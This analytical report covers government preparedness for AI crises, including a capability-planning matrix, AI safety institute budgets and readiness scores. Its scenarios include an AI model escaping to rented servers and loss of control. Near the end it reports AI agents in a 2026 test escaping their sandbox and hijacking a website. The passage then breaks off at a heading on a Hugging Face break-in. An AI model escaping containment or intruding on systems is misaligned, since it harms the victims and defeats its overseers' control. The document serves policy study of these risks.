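An exercise shows how officials handle one crisis, but no government can rehearse every crisis that AI might cause. Mengesha and colleagues propose a desk-based check that covers many more. They collect varied scenarios without ranking them by likelihood, ask which capabilities a government would need in each, and prioritize the ones that help in many scenarios or in the worst ones. In a small pilot, they judged that existing institutions could improvise more of the response to AI-assisted biological and cyber threats than to loss of control over AI or a concentration of power.

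Defence and homeland security planners already use this approach, which they call capability-based planning. The usual alternative is to estimate the likelihood and impact of each risk and prepare for those that rank highest. Mengesha and colleagues object that expert forecasts about AI differ by orders of magnitude. A plan for one scenario also rarely fits the crisis that arrives, as the UK found when it faced COVID-19 after planning for influenza.

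### Building the matrix

The researchers chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyber threats. To get a varied set of scenarios, they picked three yes-or-no questions, or axes, for each class. For cyber threats, they asked whether anyone intends the harm, whether only a few actors have access to the AI capability, and whether the AI system takes the decisive step without human approval. Three questions give eight combinations of answers, and the researchers looked for a scenario to fit each one. One combination is an unintended attack by a widely available system acting without human approval.

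The axes keep the list from filling up with near-duplicate scenarios, but someone still has to choose the axes. When several scenarios fitted a combination, the researchers preferred the more severe ones. The full matrix has 28 scenarios, not the 32 that eight in each of four classes would make, so a few combinations apparently have none.

The matrix also has 65 capabilities, each written as a function applied to a target. "Contain × compute", for instance, means being able to cut off an AI system's computing power. For every pair of capability and scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions:

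- **Applicable (A):** Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable (D):** Could a generally competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- **Necessary (N):** Would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?

The rater then gives two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) runs from negligible to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities (X) are the side effects of using the capability, where 1 means it requires only money and effort and 3 means it causes severe harm, such as damage that lasts for years after the measure ends. Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to human existence.

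Raters have to decide when in the scenario the government would act. They choose the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know and agree that it should act, and the action could still reach its target. To do this, they have to guess how soon ministers would recognise the crisis, which the players in RAND's exercises spent time debating.

### Two decision rules and an invented example

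To turn the ratings into priorities, Mengesha and colleagues count the scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions. Two of their rules are:

**No-regret score = number of scenarios where A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2**

**Insurance score = number of scenarios where N = 1, E ≥ 2 and S ≥ 2**

The no-regret rule favors capabilities that often help and don't do severe damage, while the insurance rule favors those that would be essential to a government in a global catastrophe or worse.

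The invented matrix below has three capabilities and four scenarios. Each cell gives N, E and X in that order, and a dash means the capability does not apply.

| Capability | Hospital cyberattack (S = 1) | Release of an engineered virus (S = 2) | AI model escapes to rented servers (S = 3) | Officials use AI to seize power (S = 2) | No-regret score | Insurance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
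| Convene a crisis team | 0, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Suspend an AI service | 0, 2, 2 | – | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Shut down data centres | 0, 2, 3 | – | 1, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 2 |

Shutting down data centres gets a no-regret score of zero because its side effects are severe in every scenario where it applies. Under the insurance rule, which ignores side effects, it ties for first place. A government that used only the no-regret rule would never acquire the power to take the most effective action against the escaped model.

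Neither rule uses the deployable rating. Convening a crisis team scores the same whether a government could do it in an afternoon or would need a year to prepare. The scores therefore indicate which capabilities are valuable, but a government would still have to check for D = 0 ratings to see which ones it must build in advance.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Members of the research team assigned the ratings, and they describe the numbers as illustrative. A full matrix would have 65 × 28 = 1,820 pairs, with up to five judgements for each, and would need far more expert time. The team also tried using language models as raters, but would want to validate them against experts first.

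The clearest pattern is in the shortfall between the capabilities that scenarios called for and those a government could improvise, which was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power, compared with 38 percent for biological threats and 36 percent for cyber threats. The four classes called for a similar range of capabilities, so the difference comes mostly from what governments could improvise. This is plausible, because many countries have public health laboratories and cyber emergency teams, but hardly any official has experience of stopping an AI system that its developer can't control.

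That lack of experience also makes the ratings less reliable. The researchers accept that the ratings are "informed guesses" where no state has ever acted. The pilot gives equal weight to 13 capabilities, so changing the ratings of three of them throughout the loss-of-control class could move that class's figure by about 23 points, nearly the whole difference between its figure and the one for biological threats.

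A small shortfall also doesn't mean a country is well prepared. Respondents to the 2024 United Nations survey thought institutions were slightly less prepared for a cybersecurity breakdown than for AI. Both results could be right if cyber teams can start work at once but are too small for a major attack.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the decision rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start on these before deciding how much risk to accept. However, the rules agree partly because they overlap. One rule counts scenarios where E ≥ 2 and X = 1, all of which also pass the no-regret rule.

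The order changed when the researchers counted only decisive capabilities (E = 3 and X ≤ 2). Institutional mobilisation met this standard in one of the 28 scenarios (4 percent), while containing an AI system already in use did so in nine (32 percent). Coordination seems to be helpful in most crises but not enough to end them.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities were rated necessary. If that is correct, scores for single capabilities are misleading in those scenarios, because a government with six of the 12 would fail just as one with none would. A government would need to build and test all 12. But raters may be too quick to call a capability necessary. During COVID-19, American politicians worked around some obstacles that had seemed serious in the Crimson Contagion exercise.

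The pilot offers less guidance on insurance. Only seven scenarios counted as existential, and the researchers had not yet rated the severity of the cyber scenarios, so a rule based on severity could not properly cover the cyber scenarios. The capabilities needed only in existential scenarios were all forms of containment, applied to computing power, AI models, systems in use and infrastructure. The list is short enough for a government to examine each capability individually.

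### The American planning scenarios

The US government did something similar on a much larger scale after the attacks of September 11, 2001. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) describes how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started with 15 scenarios from the president's Homeland Security Council. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. DHS listed more than 1,600 tasks that the scenarios would require, picked out about 300 critical ones, and grouped these into a Target Capabilities List of 36 items.

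The council left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster. It excluded events for which it thought responders already had well-tested capabilities, and events that needed only some of the capabilities covered by another scenario. DHS chose not to rank the scenarios by probability because the chance of a terrorist attack was so uncertain.

The terrorism scenarios affected the list of capabilities less than their share of the scenarios suggests, though Mengesha and colleagues argue that having so many skewed it. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities were useful for all kinds of hazards, and DHS estimated that responders would need about 80 percent of the tasks whatever the scenario. Five of the six capabilities specific to terrorism concerned prevention, which makes sense because police can prevent an attack, unlike a hurricane.

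A list is fairly robust to this kind of bias, because a capability appears once however many scenarios call for it. The no-regret and insurance scores are more sensitive because they count scenarios. In the invented matrix, splitting the seizure of power into two similar scenarios would raise the insurance score for shutting down data centres to 3 and leave the crisis team's score at 2. The three axes make such duplication less likely within a class, but they don't justify giving the four classes roughly equal influence.

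In *A Methodology for a Qualitative Assessment of Target Capabilities*, von Winterfeldt and Mayank had already rated the 37 capabilities on the 2007 version of the American list against a single scenario, an attack with an improvised bomb. Mengesha and colleagues add more scenarios. They also want governments to revise the scenarios at agreed points, because the American scenarios kept shaping the capability list long after the threats had changed.

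### AI in the UK's risk and capability assessments

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the classified risk assessment behind the UK's National Risk Register excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Under the published rules in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials assess malicious risks over two years but non-malicious ones over a longer horizon of five. The lowest likelihood band covers anything under 0.2 percent, and the worst-case scenarios leave out "highly unlikely extremes".

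The register also covers only acute risks, meaning sudden events that need an emergency response, and this rule probably matters more for AI. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses it separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The analysis does not score likelihood because the government considers probabilistic methods less effective for long-term problems.

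Officials who assess an acute risk must consider how AI could make it worse, so an AI-assisted attack on hospitals falls under cyberattacks. The entry on AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis also notes that AI might be used to design biological weapons. But an AI model that escaped its developer's control has no obvious place in either document. It would be an emergency, which the chronic analysis isn't designed for, and the entry on AI covers bias, job losses, disinformation and misuse but not loss of control. The UK's system is therefore weakest on loss of control, one of the two classes of threat for which the pilot found improvisation hardest.

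A likelihood threshold alone would not necessarily exclude severe AI risks. The Delphi panel's estimate of a 21.5 percent chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 would fall in the register's 5 to 25 percent band, the same as a pandemic. Forecasting tournaments' estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent, for a far deadlier catastrophe, would fall in the bottom two bands. The comparison is rough, since none of these estimates is specifically about the UK. Still, they span most of the register's five bands, which supports using a method that doesn't start with likelihood.

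The UK's closest equivalent to the matrix is the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal government review of 23 response capabilities. Officials test these capabilities against the worst-case scenarios in the government's planning assumptions, so the review can reveal a weakness in handling AI crises only if one of those scenarios has similar consequences. The scenarios are likely to cover the skills needed after an AI-assisted cyberattack, because the government would need the same skills to restore hospital services after any other attack. They are less likely to cover a task such as cutting off an escaped model's access to rented servers.

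The Cabinet Office reports that the government is addressing "systemic findings" from the 2026 assessment, but outsiders can't tell what they are. A team supported by the Government Office for Science challenged the results of that assessment, which checked capabilities. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the statistician David Spiegelhalter called for a red team to challenge an earlier stage, the risk assessment itself. If the risk assessment omits a risk, a team checking capabilities may never consider it. The Cabinet Office is now reviewing the risk assessment's method, including whether to use several scenarios for each risk, and plans to make changes from 2027.

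The two approaches could complement each other, since the matrix concerns a generic government and the UK assessment concerns a real one. Running AI scenarios through the UK assessment would measure a preparedness gap directly, without subtracting one survey score from another. The researchers found no body in charge of working out which capabilities AI crises would require across departments. They recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis in advance, which would cost very little.

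### Whether to ignore likelihood

The main objection to treating scenarios equally is that a government may spread its money across unlikely ones. State and local officials raised a similar objection in 2005, questioning whether the American scenarios were plausible. GAO could not see how DHS would decide which gaps to fund first, because DHS had not compared the risks. In the invented matrix, the no-regret rule gives a hospital cyberattack no more weight than a seizure of power, and the insurance rule gives it none. A government that followed only the insurance rule could prepare for an escaped AI model and leave its hospitals exposed to attacks by ordinary criminals.

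Mengesha and colleagues reply that nobody can estimate the likelihoods well enough to rely on them. Anyone who trusts a forecast can give more weight to the more likely scenarios without repeating the ratings, but the results then depend on the likelihood estimates that the method is meant to avoid. The researchers concede that equal weights are "a stance and not neutrality", because the choice of scenarios then determines what counts.

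They also compared their scenarios with five possible worlds from the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In a first attempt at matching, they found that every scenario could occur in at least two of the worlds. The government therefore can't dismiss the scenarios as outside the futures it already considers. But fitting two of five imagined worlds doesn't give a scenario a 40 percent chance of happening, so the comparison doesn't answer the objection.

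There is also a political argument for this method. In their evidence to the House of Lords committee, Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman pointed out that any one major risk is unlikely to occur during a government's term, so governments have little incentive to prepare for it. Ranking risks by likelihood gives governments another reason to delay preparing.

Ignoring likelihood altogether still wastes information. Officials may not know whether the chance of losing control of an AI system is 0.1 percent or 10 percent, but they can be confident that another cyberattack on a hospital will come sooner. They could use the matrix to identify which judgements about likelihood matter. In the invented example, the crisis team ranks first under the no-regret rule whatever the weights, because it passes in every scenario. Under the insurance rule, the crisis team and the data-centre shutdown both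 pass in the escaped-model scenario, so to rank them officials would only have to judge whether the release of an engineered virus is more likely than a seizure of power.

Cost is a harder problem, because a capability that requires only money and effort gets X = 1 whether it is a contact list or a billion-pound laboratory. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings can't determine how to allocate resources. A government can reasonably update a contact list without knowing which crisis will come, but it needs at least a rough idea of how likely a scenario is before it pays for a laboratory that would help only in that scenario.

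## Counting public money spent on AI risks

Budget tracking measures how much money a government commits to its preparations. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress allocated up to $10 million to the main US centre for testing advanced AI models. The UK planned to spend £66 million on its equivalent in 2025/26. Spending totals depend on what qualifies as work on AI risks, even though the figures come from official documents and look more solid than survey answers or expert ratings. Relevant spending at just one American agency can come to $11 million or $144 million, depending on the definition used.

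### Deciding what to count

A narrow definition might include only bodies whose main job is to find or reduce harm from AI. A broader one would add programmes that reduce such harm as part of wider work, such as general cyber defence.

The US testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* provides enough detail to try several definitions on the same year:

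| What is counted, fiscal year 2026 | Total |
|---|---|
| CAISI only | $11 million |
| All of NIST's work on AI | $56 million |
| AI, plus cybersecurity and privacy | $144 million |

The second total includes research on measuring how well AI systems perform, which helps make them safer but also helps companies sell them. The third includes security work that NIST would do even if AI did not exist, but leaving it out would exclude some of the defences a hospital would rely on in an AI-assisted attack.

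CAISI's budget isn't purely for reducing risk either. The government has requested another $16 million for it in 2027, of which $11 million is for rapid tests of AI systems' capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million is for publishing evaluations and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". Most people would count the evaluations as risk work, but the budget request doesn't list their cost separately.

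The relevant lines are often hard to find. The 2024–25 accounts of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) contain a £458 million line called "Deliver an ambitious industrial strategy", and a member of Parliament had to ask what it covered. In the government's written answer, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, Murray (2026) split the total into seven items. Almost two thirds of the money had gone to mapping and weather forecasting bodies.

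### Requested, authorised, appropriated and spent

In the US, the president requests an amount for each programme. Congress may pass a law authorising a certain sum for a programme, but the programme gets no money until Congress appropriates it in a separate law. The agency then obligates the money by hiring staff or signing contracts, which commits it to paying.

Someone looking for CAISI's annual budget could therefore find at least five figures:

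| Figure | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| Appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | $15 million |
| Authorisation in a bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 | $20 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| Proposed amendment to the House bill, withdrawn | $100 million |

Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research but "up to" $10 million to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. The $10 million is a maximum, so CAISI could receive less without breaching the instruction.

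The think tank IFP's $15 million figure for CAISI includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Including the loan is reasonable when estimating what CAISI could spend in 2026, but treating the total as a permanent budget would make the loan's end next year look like a funding cut.

Even the amount requested differs between sources. NIST's submission gives $27 million, while the slides in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) give $28 million. The difference probably comes from a $0.9 million inflation adjustment to NIST's AI programme, which the slides appear to include in CAISI's increase.

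Agencies also do not always commit money in the year Congress appropriates it. In 2025 Congress appropriated $51.0 million for NIST's AI work, but NIST obligated only $38.2 million, or 75 percent. In 2026 it received $56.0 million and expected to obligate $70.0 million. Appropriations therefore grew 10 percent, while obligations were expected to grow 83 percent. The two-year totals are almost identical ($107.0 million appropriated and $108.2 million obligated or expected to be), so most of the apparent surge in obligations is delayed spending.

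The $70.0 million was an estimate. The executive branch was still reviewing NIST's 2026 spending plan in mid-June 2026, more than eight months into the fiscal year.

Announcements are the least reliable stage at which to count public money. In *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, Kovac (2026) reported that a White House adviser expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. Before counting the $5 billion, a researcher would need to know over how many years it will be spent and whether it will come from other research.

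### Double counting and inflation

When one agency pays another, researchers can count the same money twice. IFP suggests that other agencies could pay CAISI to evaluate AI models for them. If an agency paid CAISI $2 million, the money could appear in both agencies' accounts, and a researcher who added the two together would count $4 million.

The UK has a similar problem. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The sum includes money for work that UKRI will do on behalf of DSIT, so adding it to the funding for DSIT's AI programmes could count some of the money twice.

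Inflation reduces what a flat budget can buy. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years. With 2 percent inflation, the £60 million for 2029/30 would buy as much as £55.4 million did in 2025/26 (60 ÷ 1.02⁴). That is 16 percent less than the 2025/26 budget, although DSIT describes the funding as enough to maintain current operations. AISI still lists its funding as £66 million a year on its website.

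DSIT warns that all these figures are a guide and may not match what it eventually spends.

### What the health security counts showed

Researchers have been counting US government spending on biological threats since the early 2000s. Sell and Watson (2013) found $6.69 billion for civilian biodefence in the proposed budget for fiscal 2014. Of this, $835 million (12 percent) was for programmes solely for biodefence and $5.86 billion (88 percent) was for programmes that also had other purposes, so including the second group made the total eight times as large.

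Neither total is wrong, because hospital preparedness programmes help after a biological attack but also after an earthquake. A researcher could count half of their cost, but would rarely have a good reason to choose half over a quarter. Reporting the two groups separately, as Sell and Watson did, at least shows readers how much the total depends on the classification. Most defences against AI-assisted attacks would probably fall into the mixed group too.

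The series later expanded to cover health security in general, including chemical and nuclear threats, pandemic influenza and preparedness for many kinds of hazard. *Federal funding for health security in FY2019* (Watson, 2018) combined the president's request for 2019 with updated figures for 2018 and actual funding for 2010 to 2017. The newest figure in such a series is always the least certain, so comparing it with older ones without allowing for this could show a change that never happened.

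Outbreaks make the trend harder to interpret. Congress appropriated emergency money in fiscal 2015 for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and again in March 2020, when it provided $8.3 billion for COVID-19. If emergency money counts as preparedness spending, a country seems best prepared in the year when it is already responding to an outbreak. Counts should therefore separate emergency funding from regular budgets.

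Attention may not last, either. The US Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) is the country's preparedness agency, and its *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* proposes $3.3 billion for 2027, about 10 percent less than in 2026. One proposed cut six years after COVID-19 doesn't show that funding always falls after an outbreak, but a government that wants steady preparation can't rely on emergency bills.

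The counts covered only federal money. Watson notes that states, tribes, local governments and private companies share responsibility for health security. If the federal government cut a grant and states replaced it, the federal total would fall without any change in what hospitals could do. The totals also couldn't show whether the money had bought a working capability. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) called on the White House to publish a count across all agencies and the results each programme was meant to achieve.

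Congress later required part of this by law. The White House budget office must define biodefence, analyse federal programmes and prepare a combined budget every year from fiscal 2023 (OMB, 2023). With a similar law for AI risks, outside researchers would not have to reconstruct the total themselves. The law's definition of AI risk spending would need to stay fairly stable, because agencies could otherwise show growth by relabelling old programmes.

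### Money needed and money available

Health agencies have also estimated that preparing vaccines, drugs and other medical defences will cost $53.5 billion for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*. If funding stays flat, they will get $20 billion, or 37 percent of that amount, leaving a shortfall of $33.5 billion.

However, the agencies that would receive the money made the estimate. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) also states that it reflects assessed need and does not replace the president's budget request, so a large estimated need doesn't mean the government has decided to meet it.

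IFP made a similar estimate for CAISI. It listed the tasks that the government's 2025 AI Action Plan gives the centre, then estimated the staff, computing power and contracts each would require. By its estimate, a limited version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year, and one equipped for every task would cost $84 million. IFP puts CAISI's current budget at $15 million, which is $11 million short of the limited version and $69 million short of the full one. The president's request would cover the limited version.

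The estimate covers only one centre, not all of the country's defences against AI risks. It also depends on assumptions about what the tasks require. Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind the House bill and the $100 million amendment, called $20 million a year insufficient, but acknowledged that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

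### The British and American testing centres

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Latest annual funding | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year planned | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Part of a NIST AI programme with 93 posts |
| Planned change | Flat budget to 2029/30 | $27 million and 34 more posts requested for 2027 |

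The staff figures count different things. AISI's figure excludes its policy and operations teams, and NIST's 93 posts include some for AI work outside CAISI. NIST also expected the equivalent of only 82 full-time staff in 2026, because some posts would be vacant for part of the year.

CAISI receives about one eighth as much as its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story. That fits AISI's £60 million, or $80 million at $1.33 to the pound. AISI has about five times as much as CAISI if CAISI's loan is included, and will have three times as much if Congress grants the $27 million request. The ratio falls to 1.4 if AISI is compared with all of NIST's AI work, but that comparison would be unfair unless the British total also included AI research at the UK's measurement laboratories.

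AISI's budget also understates its resources. The institute reports priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing power, and leaving this out makes it look poorer than an institute that has to rent computers at the market price. But adding the full £1.5 billion to its annual budget would overstate its resources, because AISI shares the machines with other researchers and they last for several years.

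IFP also compares spending with the size of each government. If the US devoted the same share of its government budget to its testing centre as the UK does, it would spend $850 million a year. This comparison gives some indication of how much each government values the work, but it is a poor estimate of need, because testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. Adjusting for population or government size would make more sense for spending on protecting hospitals, since a larger country has more of them.

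IFP's estimate of $84 million is close to AISI's budget, but this isn't independent evidence that the amount is right, because IFP checked its estimates against staffing at AISI and similar organisations.

The European Union's AI Office is hard to include in the comparison. It both enforces the AI Act and evaluates models, so its costs include legal work that neither testing centre does. It is also part of the European Commission, which pays for some of what a separate agency would have to buy. A fair comparison would count only its technical evaluation staff and the contracts that support them.

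### Comparing risk spending with AI investment

Over the four years to 2029/30, UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI is almost seven times AISI's planned £240 million. DSIT (2026) also reports up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British AI firms. These figures suggest that the UK gives promoting AI a higher priority than testing its dangers. They don't show that £240 million is too little, and some UKRI-funded research may make AI safer.

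Companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI. At a round figure of $300 billion, CAISI's $10 million would be $1 for every $30,000 they invest. This ratio is more useful for judging whether the government can compete for staff than whether it spends enough on testing. Companies and testing centres hire some of the same people, but most private investment pays for chips, data centres and power, and doubling the number of data centres doesn't double the cost of testing a model.

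International data on budgets for AI risks is scarce, and the current OECD questionnaire won't provide much. In its AI Policy Toolkit, the OECD (2026) asks governments whether their national AI strategy has a multi-year budget line, and whether they track contributions from companies and other partners. Governments answer by ticking "no / don't know", "planned", "in progress" or "yes / implemented". A country that has set aside $1 million can tick the same box as one that has set aside $1 billion. The questionnaire also asks about incident reporting and about finding AI systems that threaten national security, but not what governments spend on either. Asking for amounts would make the answers far more useful.

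### Whether spending indicates preparedness

A commitment is harder to fake in a budget than in a strategy, because spending more on one programme usually means spending less on another. NIST's budget submission for 2027 describes quantum technology, biotechnology and cybersecurity as priorities whose funding it "protects", but its tables show cuts of $29.5 million, $20.4 million and $4.5 million respectively. AI is the only programme with an increase. A researcher who scored countries on their stated priorities would miss this difference.

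The increase shows that the government values CAISI's work, though perhaps not mainly for safety. The first reasons NIST gives for the money are to speed up innovation and to help American AI dominate foreign competitors. The same tests can serve both safety and competition, since a centre that examines Chinese models for security flaws learns about dangers as well as the competition.

A low budget may also mean that a government's measures are cheap. A government can decide in advance when an AI incident counts as a national crisis, and who will lead the response, for little more than the cost of a few meetings. These decisions might help more in the first hours of a crisis than an expensive laboratory, but they would add almost nothing to a count of public spending.

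High spending can achieve little if an agency can't hire or keep the right people. NIST's request includes salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000 for AI scientists and cyberattack specialists. IFP argues that hiring senior researchers would require paying more than the normal federal maximum. ABC News reported that CAISI's director was fired within days of being hired in April 2026, that a replacement resigned after a few months, and that the centre still had no permanent head in November.

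CAISI also stopped publishing its evaluations, and by August Congress was asking why. The number of published reports is the only performance measure NIST gives for the requested increase. NIST planned eight reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it, or $4 million for each additional report, so it presumably expects the money to pay for more than reports. If CAISI publishes nothing, it will miss its target with or without the increase. It may still be testing models and reporting privately to officials, which would help the government but leave outsiders unable to check the work.

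Budget counts miss both classified work by intelligence agencies and what AI companies spend on their own safety research and testing. If a country required companies by law to pay for independent tests, it might become better prepared while its public spending stayed the same.

Evidence from COVID-19 gives little reason to treat spending as a substitute for measuring capabilities. The financing indicator in the Global Health Security Index had almost no correlation with mortality, although it did not count dollars spent. Budget figures are most useful for checking particular promises. If a strategy calls for 50 inspectors and the budget pays for five, the government cannot carry out the strategy as written.

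### Whether public concern moves budgets

Concern about AI and spending on its risks have both grown in the US since 2021. The government founded CAISI, under another name, only in 2023. AI's capabilities and the industry's lobbying, among other things, also grew in this period, so the two trends can't show that public opinion caused the increase in spending.

Recent funding proposals seem to have followed events more closely than they followed polls. Between March and September 2026, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good hardly changed, while Anthropic and OpenAI released models that were much better at cyberattacks. IFP notes that the government prepared its $27 million request for CAISI before these releases. In June, after the releases, Obernolte proposed $100 million, and the committee's chairman also wanted more than the bill's $20 million.

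Even so, public concern may have made lawmakers more willing to respond. These were also only proposals. In November, Congress had still not settled funding for the fiscal year that began in October, and a stopgap law was due to expire on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*).

Governments can also cut related spending while concern persists. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) reported that the president's 2027 budget would cut about $707 million from CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. That is 44 times the increase requested for CAISI. CISA already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk. A narrow count of AI risk spending would show a large rise in the request, while one that included civilian cyber defence would show a much larger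 fall. Whether spending appears to rise with concern would therefore depend on which definition is used.

A better test would follow many countries for several years and check whether concern rises before spending does, allowing for the time budgets take to change. In June 2026, NIST was already turning to its request for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. Unless Congress changed the 2027 budget or passed emergency funding, a shift in opinion that summer could not have affected NIST's spending until more than a year later. Comparing polls and budgets from the same year would miss such an effect even if it were large.

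## Whether the pandemic evidence applies to AI readiness scores

No event like COVID-19 has yet tested AI readiness scores, so nobody knows whether high-scoring countries would cope better with a serious AI incident. The record of the pandemic scores is a good reason not to assume they would. It is weaker evidence that AI scores are wrong, because it comes from a single disease and AI harms are much harder to compare across countries. Two events in 2026 offer a first look at how the arrangements counted in these scores work in practice. In one, AI agents broke into another company, and in the other, website operators rushed to repair flaws in software that most websites use.

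### The argument and its premises

The case against trusting AI scores runs as follows:

1. Pandemic preparedness scores mostly counted formal capacities, such as plans, laws and laboratories.
2. Those scores tracked COVID-19 outcomes weakly, or only after researchers adjusted the data.
3. AI readiness scores also mostly count formal capacities.
4. Therefore, nobody should trust AI readiness scores to predict how well countries will cope with harm from AI.

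The Global Health Security (GHS) Index also scored background conditions, such as effective government, which most AI scores leave out. This difference strengthens the argument rather than weakening it, because those conditions were the part of the index most closely related to mortality.

The claim that the scores were only weakly related to outcomes is easier to dispute. Ledesma and colleagues found in 2024 that better-prepared countries counted a larger share of their infections and deaths. High-income countries reported 28.2 percent of their estimated infections, while sub-Saharan Africa reported 0.45 percent. At equal infection rates, high-income countries would therefore have reported about sixty times as many cases per person. When the researchers used estimates of all infections, a 10 percent higher GHS Index score was associated with 13.5 percent fewer infections in the first 100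 days and 9.1 percent fewer in the first 300.

If those figures are right, the analogy suggests AI readiness scores also contain some information about outcomes. But the infection totals come from the same modelling group as the disputed death estimates. A cautious version of the premise still holds: the pandemic scores may have had some predictive value, but researchers needed several years to find it and still disagree about how much there was.

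AI scores also vary in how closely they resemble the pandemic scores. The World Internet Conference requires records of action for some of its ratings, so evidence about inventories of plans and laboratories is less relevant to those ratings. That evidence is more relevant to the International Monetary Fund's index.

Even if all three premises hold, they don't show that AI scores will fail. The pandemic evidence covers one disease and two scores that agreed closely with each other, so it is close to a sample of one. The conclusion is only that AI scores, like any others, shouldn't be trusted as forecasts until someone has checked their forecasts. The GHS Index was very detailed, and its top-ranked country still did badly against COVID-19, so an AI index's apparent thoroughness is not enough reason to trust it.

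### One pandemic and many kinds of AI harm

COVID-19 was an unusually good test of country scores. It reached nearly every country within months, it was the same disease everywhere, and researchers could count deaths, though they disagreed about the totals. National governments also controlled much of the response, including borders and schools.

AI harms range from fraud with cloned voices to faked election videos and break-ins by AI agents, and a country may handle one of these well and another badly. Exposure also varies, so a country with few incidents may be well prepared, or it may use little AI and attract few criminals. COVID-19 researchers had to allow for differences in age and timing, but they could assume that almost every country had faced the virus.

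Some of the most serious AI incidents start at a handful of companies, which makes it awkward to count incidents by country. In May 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hijacked a German website, according to Reuters reporting cited by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. If incidents are counted where the victim is, this one adds to Germany's total, although German officials had no control over a test at an American company. Counting by origin would add it to the total for the US, where the most relevant reporting law was California's.

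The right unit to score depends on the task. The developer has to keep an AI system inside its test environment, whereas a national agency and the hospitals have to restore hospital computers after an attack. Country scores make more sense for restoring the computers than for containing the AI system.

Scoring companies would measure preparedness closer to where such incidents begin, but there would be very few cases to compare. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine leading AI companies, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. With nine, the correlation between grades and incidents would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant.

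### What could count as an outcome

The most obvious outcome measure is the OECD's count of AI incidents and hazards reported in the news. Its monthly average rose from about 225 in 2024 to 383 in 2025 and more than 575 in the first eight months of 2026.

Some of that rise may come from media coverage. Journalists probably write about AI more than they did in 2024, so they may now report events they would once have ignored. Researchers could partly correct for this by dividing the number of incidents by the number of news stories about AI.

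Uneven reporting is a bigger problem when comparing countries. A country with a free press, active courts and an agency that publishes incidents will have more of its failures on record than one where companies keep quiet. The better-governed country may therefore look less safe, just as well-prepared countries looked worse in early studies of COVID-19. Pandemic researchers could use excess deaths instead, because many countries register nearly all deaths whatever the cause, but no country keeps an equivalent register of AI harms.

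The records also mix harm with hazards that have not yet hurt anyone, and a simple total gives every record the same weight. In 2025, a fake video claimed that a candidate for the Irish presidency had withdrawn, and the platform removed it. That video would count as much as a break-in at a major company.

Researchers could measure some AI outcomes the way they measure excess mortality, by comparing hospital computer downtime or fraud losses with the trend of earlier years. They would not need to decide whether AI was involved in each case. The figures would include harm from other causes, and many countries may not collect them consistently, but they would depend much less on what journalists noticed.

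Investigators could also measure response times by recording when someone first had a warning, when someone contained the harm, and when the people affected found out.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

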